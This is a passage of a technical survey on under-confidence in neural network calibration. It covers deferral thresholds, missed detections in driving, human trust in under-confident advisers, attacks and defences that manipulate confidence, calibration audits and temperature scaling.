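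In an extreme example, a network that perfectly minimizes the label smoothing loss with ε = 0.1 and ten classes never gives more than 91% confidence. A system that defers cases below 95% confidence would therefore defer every case, including those where the answer is certain.

### Is under-confidence the safer error?

Hekler and colleagues suggest that under-confidence may be an advantage in medicine, where cautious predictions are often preferable. Valdenegro-Toro also considers it a lesser error than over-confidence. Ao and colleagues argue that it can be just as problematic, because correct answers fall below the confidence threshold and experts have to check them unnecessarily.

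In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Explicit Regularisation and Dynamic Data Pruning*, Patra, Hebbalaguppe and colleagues (2022) prefer under-confident models to over-confident ones but point out that under-confidence can defeat the purpose of using a model. In their hypothetical example, a network reads chest X-rays to decide whether patients should wait for a more conclusive test on a COVID ward or an ordinary ward. Only patients whom the network clears of COVID with at least 95% confidence go to the ordinary ward. If the network is under-confident, too few patients qualify, and the network does little to relieve the COVID ward. Patients who stay there unnecessarily may also catch the disease.

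Patra and colleagues propose measuring calibration only on answers above a confidence threshold, since people will check the rest anyway. This would miss the most harmful kind of under-confidence. With a threshold of 95%, for example, the measure would leave out answers given with 90% confidence that are right 97% of the time. They also aim to increase the number of answers above the threshold, which partly makes up for this.

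The deferral rule supports the view that under-confidence is safer when a review costs much less than an error. If a review cost half as much as an error, the threshold would be 50%, and either kind of miscalibration could waste the same amount per case. The view also depends on deferral leading to something safe, which may fail to happen in several ways.

The reviewer may be less accurate than the model. If reviewers are wrong in a share u of cases, the expected loss from deferring is r + u × e, and the threshold falls to 1 − u − r / e. Suppose that on some group of cases the model is right 97% of the time and the reviewers 95%. If under-confidence leads to these cases being deferred, the error rate rises from 3% to 5% and the reviewers have more work.

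An under-confident model may also defer more cases than reviewers have time to check. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 cases a day and its doctors can review 100. The model is right on 99% of the 900 easy cases and 80% of the 100 hard ones, and it defers any case where its confidence is below 95%. If it is calibrated, it defers the hard cases, the doctors correct them, and about 9 errors remain among the easy ones. If it instead gives the easy cases 90% confidence and the hard ones 70%, it defers all 1,000. Doctors who pick 100 of these at random will review about 10 hard cases and 90 easy ones. If the hospital then acts on the model's answers for the rest, about 26 errors remain.

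Deferral can also harm the person awaiting a decision, by delaying or denying it. Rabanser and Papernot warn that systems may defer more often for some groups of people than for others, which would worsen existing disparities. Someone can lower a model's confidence on purpose to deny people a service, as Rabanser (2025) shows in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*.

Much of the harm from under-confidence is wasted reviewer time and delays to answers that were already right, whereas over-confidence lets mistakes go unchecked. Under-confidence can also cause mistakes, but only if the fallback is unreliable or overloaded.

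### When a low probability silences an alarm

Guo and colleagues describe a self-driving car that relies more on its other sensors when confidence is low, so under-confidence would only make the car needlessly cautious.

Other systems act only when the network is confident enough. An object detector proposes boxes around things in an image and gives each a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. If the score is too low, a car's software can discard the box around a real pedestrian.

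Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, give a rule for choosing this threshold. They let λ be the number of false alarms that someone would accept to avoid one missed object. If a box has a probability p of containing a real object, discarding it costs λ × p on average and keeping it costs 1 − p. The system should keep the box when:

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

If λ is 20, the threshold is about 4.8%. Suppose the detector gives a score of 3% to a group of boxes, but 10% of them are real. It discards them at an average loss of 2 per box, when keeping them would have meant a loss of 0.9. If it instead gives a score of 10% to boxes of which 3% are real, it keeps them at an average loss of 0.97, when discarding them would have meant a loss of 0.6. A score that is too low can add up to 20 to the loss per box, while one that is too high can add at most 1. In the deferral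 example, by contrast, low confidence was the less harmful error.

Taylor and colleagues add that a missed object leaves no trace while the system is running. Doctors who keep receiving easy cases can notice that something is wrong, but nobody in the car sees the bounding box that the software discarded.

### Is a missed hazard under-confidence?

A missed object can count as under-confidence or over-confidence, depending on what we take the model's answer to be. Suppose that 10% of the boxes a detector scores at 3% actually contain an object. The detector is under-confident that these boxes contain objects. But if we take its answer to be "no object", it is 97% confident and right only 90% of the time, so it is over-confident. The same ambiguity applies to the tumour model ADNEX, whose predicted risks of cancer were too low nearly everywhere.

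If the 23% excess of malignant tumours over ADNEX's predictions held at every level of risk, a woman with a true risk of 12% would get a prediction of 9.8%. A clinic that refers patients to a specialist when their predicted risk is at least 10% would not refer her.

A network whose two-class probabilities are all too close to 50% overstates small risks. With a calibration slope of 2, it assigns a 20% probability to a hazard whose true probability is 6%. If the alarm threshold is low, this produces false alarms rather than missed hazards.

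Such a network misses hazards only when the threshold is above 50%. The rule sets the threshold that high if a false alarm costs more than a miss, as it might when every alarm stops a production line. If a false alarm costs four times as much, the threshold is 80%. A network with a slope of 2 would give 70% to a fault whose true probability is 84%, so the alarm would not sound when it should.

Whether under-confidence is safe or dangerous depends on which probability is wrong and where the threshold is, and an average signed gap for the whole network doesn't show either of these.

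### Measurements from driving

*Can We Trust You?* (2019) found that an object detector built for driving was under-confident when its classification scores were above 0.7 and over-confident when they were below. Discarding every box that scored below 0.9 could therefore have removed boxes that were real more than 90% of the time. A threshold well below 0.7 would have avoided this, because all the under-confident boxes would have passed.

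Taylor and colleagues used YOLOv8x, a widely available detector, without retraining it, and set the threshold to keep the average share of missed objects per image within 20%. On one driving dataset, the share was 28% to 36% at night when they chose the threshold on clear days. On a second dataset, the share was 25.1% in fog with a single threshold for all weather, and between 18.8% and 19.4% with a separate threshold for each kind of weather.

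Oksuz and colleagues trained a detector on one set of driving images and tested it on another. At the chosen threshold, the detector missed 58.1% of the objects, and 13.2% of its reported detections were false. The change of data had mainly caused it to miss objects.

These figures show that a fixed threshold can miss many objects, but they don't show that the scores were too low. The detector may have proposed no box for an object, or it may have given a box a low score that was correct because most similar-looking boxes at night contain nothing.

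Many of the low scores at night seem to have been justified, because lowering the threshold enough to bring missed objects back within 20% left between 43 and 117 false alarms per image. If real objects had simply all scored too low, the lower threshold should have recovered them without keeping so many empty boxes. The detector apparently could not separate dim objects from background, and raising its scores would not have fixed that.

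Rabanser and Papernot found a similar problem in image classifiers. As they made the test data less like the training data, discarding the least confident answers became less effective at removing wrong ones.

### When under-confidence does no harm

Some systems use only the order of a network's confidences. For example, a hospital might have a doctor review the 10% of answers with the lowest confidence. If every confidence were lower but the order stayed the same, the doctor would review the same answers.

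The overloaded doctors in the earlier example could use this to avoid the extra errors. If they started with the cases with the lowest confidence, they would review the 100 hard ones first. About 9 errors would remain, as with the calibrated model, even though the under-confident model had deferred every case.

Rabanser and Papernot show that any correction that preserves the order of the confidence scores leaves the accepted cases unchanged for a given acceptance rate, so their accuracy doesn't change either.

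Under-confidence is also harmless if a team sets the threshold by checking results on held-out cases. In the label-smoothing example, an answer with a 95% chance of being correct gets a confidence of 86.5%. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 86.5% therefore gives the same decisions as a calibrated network would at 95%. The team could find the lower threshold without knowing that the network was under-confident.

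The threshold is then specific to that network. If the team later installs a more accurate but less confident network and keeps the old threshold, the number of deferred cases can rise sharply. A threshold calculated from costs can stay the same when the network changes, but only if each network is calibrated.

### When errors in level become errors in order

Under-confidence can change how a system ranks its predictions if it affects some cases more than others. Suppose a detector gives small objects a score of 60% and is right about them 80% of the time, while it gives large objects 70% and is right 70% of the time. A system that accepts the highest scores first will choose the large objects, although the small ones are more likely to be real. Correcting the two groups separately reverses the order, but applying a single order-preserving correction to all the scores leaves it unchanged.

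*The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) argues that such differences between groups make real detectors worse. A system with an average gap close to zero may therefore still order its cases incorrectly.

Training methods that lower confidence can also make it worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, as Xia and colleagues found for label smoothing. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The figure was 90.8% with ordinary training, 86.9% with mixup and 81.9% with label smoothing. Mixup worsened the ranking even though it improved calibration, reducing the network's ECE from 4.1% to 3.0%.

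The change in order is stronger evidence of harm than the under-confidence they also report on correct answers, because a calibrated network would look under-confident by that measure too.

The damage varied by threshold. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the right answers, 45.0% of the wrong answers also passed with ordinary training, compared with 44.8% with label smoothing and 41.2% with mixup. The damage must therefore have been at stricter thresholds, which safety-critical systems tend to need. The overall differences were much smaller on ImageNet, where the figure for a ResNet-18 fell from 85.9% to 85.7% with mixup and to 85.1% with label smoothing.

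Temperature scaling does little to repair a bad order. With two classes, it cannot change the order at all. With three or more it can, because confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread among the other classes. Rabanser and Papernot give this example:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 57.6% | 41.1% |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 51.2% | 42.8% |

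Such reversals require a particular pattern of logits. Rabanser and Papernot tested three kinds of network on CIFAR-100 and found that temperature scaling consistently improved ECE but hardly improved the choice of which answers to accept. Zhu and colleagues also found that it barely helped with that choice.

Ensembles can improve the ranking of answers by confidence, because averaging lowers confidence most where the networks disagree. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments, averaging five networks gave the largest improvement in choosing which answers to accept. An under-confident ensemble can therefore be better than a calibrated single network at identifying which cases need review.

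### Risk-coverage results

Ao and colleagues tested whether correcting miscalibration helps a system detect its own mistakes. They ranked test images by entropy, a measure of uncertainty that depends on all the class probabilities rather than just the largest. They then removed a growing share of the most uncertain images, as if sending them to experts, and measured accuracy on the rest to produce a risk-coverage curve.

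Swin, one of the clearly under-confident networks in a survey by Ao and colleagues, was the most accurate of the uncorrected ImageNet networks on the full test set. Once about 15% of the images had gone to experts, ViT was the most accurate on the rest. After Ao and colleagues applied their own correction, Swin kept the lead until about 30% of the images had gone to experts. They concluded that correcting under-confidence makes models more trustworthy.

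But each point on a risk-coverage curve compares networks after removing the same share of cases. Only the order of the confidences can affect the curve, so raising all of Swin's confidences without changing their order would have left its curve unchanged. The correction uses different temperatures for different classes, which can change the order. The improvement must have come from that reordering, so it does not show that low confidence was harmful in itself.

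Their results for ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet support the same conclusion. The label-smoothed network was the most accurate on the full test set but fell behind once only 5% of the images had gone to experts. Among the methods they compared, only temperature scaling and their own correction did better than ordinary training. The label-smoothing result fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that the technique damages the ranking of predictions by confidence.

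The curves also do not test Ao and colleagues' original argument that under-confidence sends too many correct answers to experts. To test it, they would need to fix a confidence threshold, such as 0.95, and count the correct answers below it before and after the correction. The deferral rule shows that the argument is sound for systems with such a threshold, but the experiment does not measure how large the effect is.

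### How people respond to an under-confident adviser

When a person makes the final decision, there may be no fixed confidence threshold. People compare the model's stated confidence with their own, so the level of the model's confidence matters even if it perfectly ranks predictions by how likely they are to be correct.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, ran two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave a first answer, saw an AI system's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The researchers scripted the system's answers so that 70% were right for every participant. The system's average confidence was 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest.

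Participants practised on ten photographs and then completed thirty. In the first experiment, they never learned which answers were right. In the second, the researchers told them before the practice round whether the system was under-confident, well calibrated or over-confident. During practice, the researchers told them whether each of their answers was right, and afterwards how accurate the participants and the system had been.

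| Average confidence | Extra help during practice | Adoption of advice | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 40.5% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 57.0% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 69.6% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 44.9% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 58.8% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 46.1% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

When people had no extra help, under-confidence reduced adoption of advice from 57.0% to 40.5%, and their final answers improved on their first ones by 6.5 points instead of 11.9. Over-confidence did about as much damage in this task, cutting the improvement to 7.2 points, mainly because people accepted more wrong advice.

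Part of the reason may be that the system's average confidence was lower than people's own accuracy. People working without the system were right on 65.1% of the photographs. The system was slightly more accurate, at 70%, but its average confidence was only 60%, so someone who believed that number had good reason to keep their own answer in many cases. The same 10-point gap might have mattered much less if the system had been right 95% of the time and had stated 85%, since both figures are well above what people could manage alone.

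Only 28.6% of participants with the under-confident system recognised that it was under-confident, and most thought its confidence was about right. They had little chance to find out, because in the first experiment they could only compare the system's answers with their own guesses. Even with feedback, ten photographs are too few to reliably tell a system that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time.

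When the researchers told participants that the system was under-confident, 76.2% recognised it, but the disuse rate and the gain in accuracy barely changed. Participants should have concluded that the system's answers were better than its confidence suggested. Instead, they trusted its answers less than participants in the first experiment had, although the system was equally accurate in both. Li and colleagues suggest that people may take low confidence as a sign of poor skill, as they do with other people.

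The warning had a similar side effect for the over-confident system. People accepted less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its correct advice, and the gain in accuracy did not improve significantly. Telling people that a system is miscalibrated seems to make them distrust it in general, rather than adjust its stated confidence in the right direction.

The experiments cannot rule out a moderate benefit from the warning. Each group had only 42 people, and the published variation between participants implies that the true change in the gain for the under-confident system could be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to an improvement of about 4. The comparison is also across two separate experiments, whose participants may have differed in other ways.

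Recognising cities is also not a safety-critical task. Every mistake counted the same, whereas a doctor may regard a missed cancer as much worse than an unnecessary test. Li and colleagues expect that people may be more conservative when the stakes are high. People could then check more of an over-confident system's answers, but they could also be even quicker to reject correct advice from an under-confident one.

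## Attacks and abuses that lower confidence on purpose

An attacker can make a classifier useless without changing any of its answers. Suppose a network is right on 97 of 100 scans, and doctors review every answer given with less than 95% confidence. If someone alters the scans slightly so that every confidence falls to 60%, the network still gets 97 right, so an accuracy test would not reveal the attack. But the doctors have to review all 100 scans, and they may start to ignore the network altogether.

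Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, classify attacks that lower a system's confidence as damaging its availability, because people get unnecessary work or stop using its answers. They built and tested only attacks that raise confidence, which they classify as damaging integrity because the system accepts wrong answers that a person should have checked.

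Lowered confidence can also benefit an individual. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraudster whose account a graph network has flagged with 99% confidence. The fraudster might bring the score down to 60% by dealing with both honest and fraudulent accounts. The network still labels the account as fraudulent, but the score may be too low for the bank to act automatically, so the case waits for a manual review.

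### How far confidence can fall

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, measured the effect on two image networks, ResNet-50 and ViT. Besides CIFAR-100, they used Caltech-101, a set of photographs of objects, and a set of German traffic signs. They made small changes to the images and kept only changes that left the network's answer the same:

| Images and network | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after | ECE before | ECE after |
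|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 88.1% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 5.2% | 54.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 93.5% | 88.2% | 40.4% | 6.4% | 57.2% |
| Caltech-101, ResNet-50 | 96.6% | 93.6% | 60.5% | 3.5% | 36.1% |
| Caltech-101, ViT | 96.1% | 82.5% | 53.6% | 13.7% | 42.6% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-50 | 97.2% | 98.0% | 59.1% | 1.9% | 39.6% |
| Traffic signs, ViT | 94.7% | 92.2% | 49.8% | 4.0% | 45.9% |

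ResNet-50's mean confidence on traffic signs was 59.1%, so at least 37% of its answers must have had confidence below 95%. A system that defers answers below that threshold would defer all of these, although nearly all of the network's answers were right.

The opposite attack raised the same network's mean confidence to 99.8%, but the network's ECE rose only from 1.9% to 2.9%, because over-confidence cannot exceed the error rate.

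An accurate network has far more room for under-confidence. Dang and colleagues note that the worst possible attack would reduce every confidence to 1/K, where K is the number of classes, and leave every answer unchanged. The calibration error would then be:

ECE = accuracy − 1/K

For ResNet-50 on the 43 kinds of traffic sign, this is about 95%. The measured attack fell well short of that, partly because it was designed to produce a near tie between the two most likely classes, which can leave confidence close to 50%. The formula also implies that an attack can do more damage to the calibration of a more accurate network. Dang and colleagues state that the same is true of over-confidence attacks, but this cannot hold for the usual ECE, because a network that is always right and always 100% confident has no calibration error.

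Lowering confidence also took fewer queries than raising it. Obadinma and colleagues counted how many times an attacker had to query ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 to shift its confidence by about 10 points. Starting from 90%, it took 8.5 queries on average to lower confidence and 36.5 to raise it. Starting from 80%, it took 6.5 and 9.8. Much of this gap is probably due to how odds change with probability. Going from 90% to 80% cuts the odds from 9 to 4, while going from 90% to 99% raises them from 9 to 99. From 80%, the two changes are much closer in size.

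### Attacks on the order of confidences

If an attack lowered a model's confidence in every answer but kept the answers ranked in the same order, doctors could still find most of the mistakes by checking the least confident answers first. A selective attack prevents this by lowering confidence in right answers and raising it in wrong ones.

An attacker can make a model's confidence misleading without knowing which answers are right. The attack in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) lowered high confidences and raised low ones in models that answer questions about images. Since confident answers are more often right, this made ranking answers by confidence worse than random. Afterwards, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 26% to 46% of the time, depending on the model, the questions and the method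 of measuring confidence. Reviewers who began with the least confident answers would then find fewer mistakes than if they had picked answers at random.

### Detection and access

Obadinma and colleagues tested three standard detectors of altered images. On CIFAR-100, one was 98% accurate at recognising an attack that changes answers, but only 65.5% accurate on the version that lowers confidence, where guessing would give 50%. On traffic signs, however, the same detector was still 93% accurate when the attacker had full access to the network.

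An attacker also needs some access to the network, because images altered to lower one network's confidence affect others less. Obadinma and colleagues altered images to lower ViT's confidence. When they ran these images through ResNet-50, its ECE rose from 5% to between 10% and 20%. Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) found almost no transfer in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*. Their attack made a ResNet-18 under-confident by 69 points, but images altered to attack two other networks left it slightly over-confident.

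### Which defences help

Obadinma and colleagues compared defences against the selective attack, which is harder to resist than one that only lowers confidence. These are the ECEs of ResNet-50 after the attack:

| Defence | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 41.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 64.3% | 39.6% |
| Training on images from confidence attacks | 50.4% | 32.4% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 43.1% | 16.0% |
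| Adversarial Attack Against Attackers | 22.5% | 7.1% |
| Compression scaling | 21.8% | 9.7% |

Temperature scaling hardly helps because its single parameter is fitted on unaltered images. The two best defences both adjust the network's outputs after training. Compression scaling, devised by Obadinma and colleagues, moves low confidences up into a narrower, higher range. It relies on the assumption that an accurate network is rarely uncertain, so low confidence is more likely to come from an attack. But it also raises confidence in answers that are rightly uncertain, and a system with a fixed confidence threshold may then accept them.

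Ordinary adversarial training has a different drawback. It reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 88% to 79%, and it also tends to leave networks under-confident before anyone attacks them. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) tested 23 adversarially trained networks. They measured the direction of the error, which Grabinski and colleagues had left open, and found that 21 of the 23 were under-confident on unaltered images. Many of the networks had also been trained with heavy data augmentation, so adversarial training may not be the only cause.

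They also derived why this should happen in a two-class problem. Suppose an answer has a true probability z and an attacker can always shift the network's probability by β. The loss is then lowest when the network's confidence is:

z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.1, this gives 82%. Label smoothing with ε = 2β would produce the same confidence. The derivation assumes that training reaches a stable balance between the network and the attacker, which may not happen in practice.

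Attacks did affect these networks less. The attack that lowers confidence increased their average under-confidence from 19 to 28 points on CIFAR-10 and from 11.5 to 22.5 points on ImageNet. However, the attack could also change the networks' answers, so a fall in accuracy may hide part of the fall in confidence. Some networks also resisted mainly because their confidence was already low. The one that ranked second for resistance on CIFAR-10 was under-confident by 39 points before the attack and 44 after.

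To try to avoid this, Cheng and colleagues altered training images so that the network still classified them correctly but with very low confidence, then trained it to give the correct label with high confidence. In one example, the alteration lowered a network's confidence that a photograph showed a Samoyed dog from 40.1% to 2.3%. Of the training methods they compared on CIFAR-10, this one resisted the under-confidence attack best. Combining it with ordinary adversarial training protected about as well against both kinds of attack. Two methods that counter over-confidence by lowering confidence on altered images made networks more vulnerable to the under-confidence attack.

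That last result is weak evidence that under-confidence needs its own correction. The paper is an unfinished draft with two empty results tables, and its result conflicts with the table above, where training on images from confidence attacks did worse than ordinary adversarial training. The difference may come from the attacks, since Obadinma and colleagues trained on both over- and under-confident images and tested against the selective attack.

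For graph networks, the choice of calibration method mattered most. Dang and colleagues changed only the attacked node's links. On the citation network Cora, eight calibration methods had an ECE between 6.6% and 12.5% after the attack. A ninth, DCGC, which gives more weight to informative links, stayed at 2.8%.

### Denying service under the guise of caution

The owner of a model can lower its confidence too. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants but could face a discrimination case if it rejected them openly. The lender makes its model unsure about these applicants, and its normal rule for uncertain cases then sends them into a long review with extra demands. Many give up, so the regulator sees few rejections.

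Rabanser and colleagues showed that this is feasible. They retrained calibrated networks with an extreme form of label smoothing that applied only to a chosen group:

| Task | Chosen group | Share of cases | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap in the affected bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, borrowing for home improvement | 2.2% | 91.7% | 91.8% | 11 points |
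| Estimating age from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 56.9% | 57.0% | 33 points |
| Sorting photographs into 20 categories | Willow trees | 1.0% | 84.0% | 83.9% | 58 points |

Accuracy within each group hardly changed either, so an audit comparing accuracy between groups would not detect the manipulation. A calibration audit can detect it, because the model is right about the chosen people far more often than its confidence implies.

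The overall ECE is a poor test for this. A group that makes up 1% of cases can add at most one percentage point to it, however far the owner lowers the model's confidence on them. Yet the published ECE for the photographs rose from 6.6% to 18.2%, so the retraining must have disturbed other confidences too, or the test data must have contained more willows. A more careful owner might raise the ECE less. Rabanser and colleagues therefore propose an audit that checks every confidence bin separately and fails the model if the gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin is too large.

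The auditor also has to know that the scores come from the real model. A dishonest lender could invent them or run the audit on an honest copy. But lenders do not want to hand over their models, which are trade secrets. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, resolves this in three steps:

1. The lender commits to one model, in a way that hides its contents but prevents any later change.
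2. It runs that model on a reference dataset and proves that each confidence really came from it.
3. It proves whether the gap in every bin is below a public limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

For this to protect applicants, the model that the lender commits to must also be the one that decides their cases.

The proof shows that the calculation was done correctly, but not that the reference data were well chosen. Suppose a lender lowers its model's confidence to 60% for a group on whom the model is right 94% of the time. The reference data contain 20 people from this group and 80 other applicants for whom 60% is the correct confidence. The model is right about roughly 67 of these 100 people, so the gap between its accuracy and its confidence is 7 points. If the data contain only five people from the group, the gap shrinks to 2 points, and an auditor who tolerates a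 gap of 5 points will pass the model. Detection also became less reliable in the experiments as the reference data included fewer people from the chosen group.

It therefore matters who supplies the data. If the auditor does, the lender cannot leave anyone out, but new cases with known outcomes are expensive to collect. Data from the lender are cheaper, but the auditor has to trust the lender to include everyone. An auditor who already suspects discrimination against a particular group could also measure the signed gap for that group alone. In the example, that gap would be −34 points regardless of how many other applicants share the bin, although five people would be too few to measure it reliably.

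A failed audit does not prove bad intent. Many networks become under-confident through ordinary training and would also fail. Over-confident models fail too, because the audit ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate further.

Computing time and data transfer limit the method for now. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model but 333 seconds for the network that estimated ages. At that rate, proofs for 1,000 photographs would take almost four days and require the two parties to exchange more than a terabyte of data.

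### When miscalibration looks like robustness

Extreme confidence in either direction can also make a model look harder to attack than it is. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, took a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative and changed only its temperature, so every altered review that fooled the original model would still fool the new versions. They then ran four standard attacks, which change words or letters until the model gives a wrong answer:

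| Version of the model | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Accuracy under the four attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.0% | 18% to 31% |
| Extremely under-confident | 89.0% | 21% to 32% |
| Extremely over-confident | 89.0% | 38% to 66% |

The attacks search for input changes that reduce the model's confidence in its answer. When confidence barely changes with the input, the search has little information to guide it and often fails. This effect was much weaker for under-confidence, and one of the four attacks worked as well on the under-confident version as on the original.

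An attacker can get around this by rescaling the logits of a copy of the model, finding inputs that fool the copy and using them on the original. Ordinary temperature scaling removed nearly all the apparent robustness of the over-confident version but not of the under-confident one, for which Raina and colleagues had to search for the temperature at which the attacks worked best. They attribute this to the narrower range of possible temperatures, which must lie between 0 and 1. The size of the distortion probably matters more. The under-confident version's mean confidence of 50.00007% implies that they had divided its logits by more than a million, so the right temperature would be below one millionth, which a search in ordinary-sized steps can easily miss.

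Few networks are anywhere near this under-confident by accident, and milder cases may not produce the illusion. But similar problems can distort tests of attacks on confidence. When Ledda and colleagues compared 23 networks, the CIFAR-10 network that seemed most resistant had a design known to mislead this kind of search, and they marked its result as unreliable.

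## Raising confidence without overshooting

Temperature scaling, the usual correction for over-confidence, also corrects under-confidence, as long as the temperature can go below 1. It takes four steps:

1. Run the trained network on labelled cases that it did not train on, and record the logits.
2. Divide every logit by a candidate temperature T and recompute the probabilities.
3. Calculate the average cross-entropy of those probabilities, and choose the T that makes it lowest.
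4. Divide the logits by that T in all later predictions.

The network's weights stay the same. The largest logit also remains the largest, so the answers don't change.

The two rain forecasters from earlier show how the search works. When they agree, their average gives 80% and is right 94.1% of the time. When they disagree, it gives 50% at every temperature, so those days have no effect on the choice of T. On the days when they agree:

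| Temperature | Confidence | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.446 |
| 1 (no change) | 80.0% | 0.305 |
| 0.5 | 94.1% | 0.224 |
| 0.25 | 99.6% | 0.330 |

A temperature of 0.5 restores calibration exactly. A temperature of 0.25 overshoots, and its loss is higher than with no correction at all.

At the best temperature, the slope of the loss is zero, which gives a simple condition:

average of z_y = average of Σ p_k z_k

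Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, and p_k is the rescaled probability of class k. The right side is what the left side would be if those probabilities were correct. In an under-confident network the left side is larger, and lowering T raises the right side until the two match. Guo and colleagues point out that finding T is a convex problem with one unknown, so any minimum a search finds is the global one. Their search took about ten iterations.

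### Searches that stop at 1

The original temperature scaling method allows any positive T. Guo and colleagues say only that values above 1 soften the probabilities, but Ao and colleagues write that the method requires a T above 1. Code that searches only above 1 will return 1 for an under-confident network and leave its confidence unchanged. The user may then conclude that temperature scaling doesn't work.

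The search range for the temperature T can easily include the values below 1 that raise confidence. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) writes T as e^τ and searches over all values of τ, which allows any positive temperature. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) sets a lower limit of 0.05, which is low enough for most networks. If the fitted temperature is at the edge of the permitted range, the range may be too narrow.

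Temperatures well below 1 occur in practice. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) tested two mildly under-confident networks on brain tumour scans. The fitted temperature averaged 0.62, and ECE fell from about 0.066 to 0.020 for one network and from 0.072 to 0.016 for the other. *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) needed temperatures of 0.41 and 0.35 for two very under-confident networks, each trained on a different material. The researchers identify the material in an image by comparing the two networks' confidences, so without a correction, the comparison would have been biased towards the material whose network was less under-confident.

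In Ao and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling reduced EfficientNet's ECE only from 14.5% to 14.4%, and their class averages imply that the network was still under-confident by about 13 points. Some temperature would have closed that gap, because mean confidence rises smoothly towards 100% as T approaches zero. The search for the best temperature seems to have failed, probably because it ended too early or ran into a limit.

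### Remedies that overshoot

Label smoothing and focal loss lower confidence by an amount chosen before training, when nobody knows how over-confident the network would have been, so they can easily go too far. In Ao and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet comparison, described earlier, focal loss moved the weighted score from +6.4 to −5.4 while ECE improved slightly. Someone who looked only at ECE might therefore strengthen focal loss, which would make the network even more under-confident.

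Two more recent methods also overshot. A variant of focal loss that adjusts its strength for each example scored −5.5. Margin-based label smoothing, which penalises only large differences between logits, scored −3.3. The scores are unreliable because they group cases by true label, but both methods' reliability diagrams also show accuracy above confidence. Temperature scaling has the advantage of measuring the error before correcting it. Applied to the ordinary network, it gave the lowest ECE of these methods, 1.40%, with a score of +1.3.

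Applying such a remedy to a network that is already under-confident does more damage. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026) adapted CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, to new tasks. They found that adapted networks were under-confident on the classes used for training. On those classes, margin-based label smoothing raised the average ECE of one adaptation method from 3.2% to 8.4%.

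### When both errors are present

A single temperature moves every confidence in the same direction, so it cannot correct both errors at once. In the first section's example, a model was under-confident by 15 points on one group of 100 answers and over-confident by 15 on another. If there are two classes, the first group needs a temperature of 0.37 and the second needs 2.12. Minimising the loss over all 200 answers gives 1.88:

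| Answers | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 75% | 60% | 55% |
| Second 100 | 80% | 95% | 83% |

The result is close to what would correct the over-confident group, because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. ECE falls from 15% to 11%, but the under-confident group becomes more under-confident, and the overall signed gap goes from zero to about −8.5 points.

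Real networks show a milder version of the problem. Ao and colleagues' class averages make it possible to calculate signed gaps before and after temperature scaling:

| Network | Signed gap before | ECE before | Signed gap after | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | −8.6 points | 8.7% | −0.1 points | 2.1% |
| DeiT | −6.4 points | 6.4% | +1.5 points | 3.3% |
| CoaT | −7.6 points | 7.6% | +0.2 points | 3.0% |
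| ConvMixer | −16.4 points | 17.4% | −2.2 points | 8.9% |

The correction turned an error that was nearly all under-confidence into a mixture of under-confidence and over-confidence. ConvMixer's remaining 8.9% error consists of about 5.5 points of under-confidence and 3.4 of over-confidence, the latter up from about half a point before the correction. The temperature was too low for some of its answers and too high for others.

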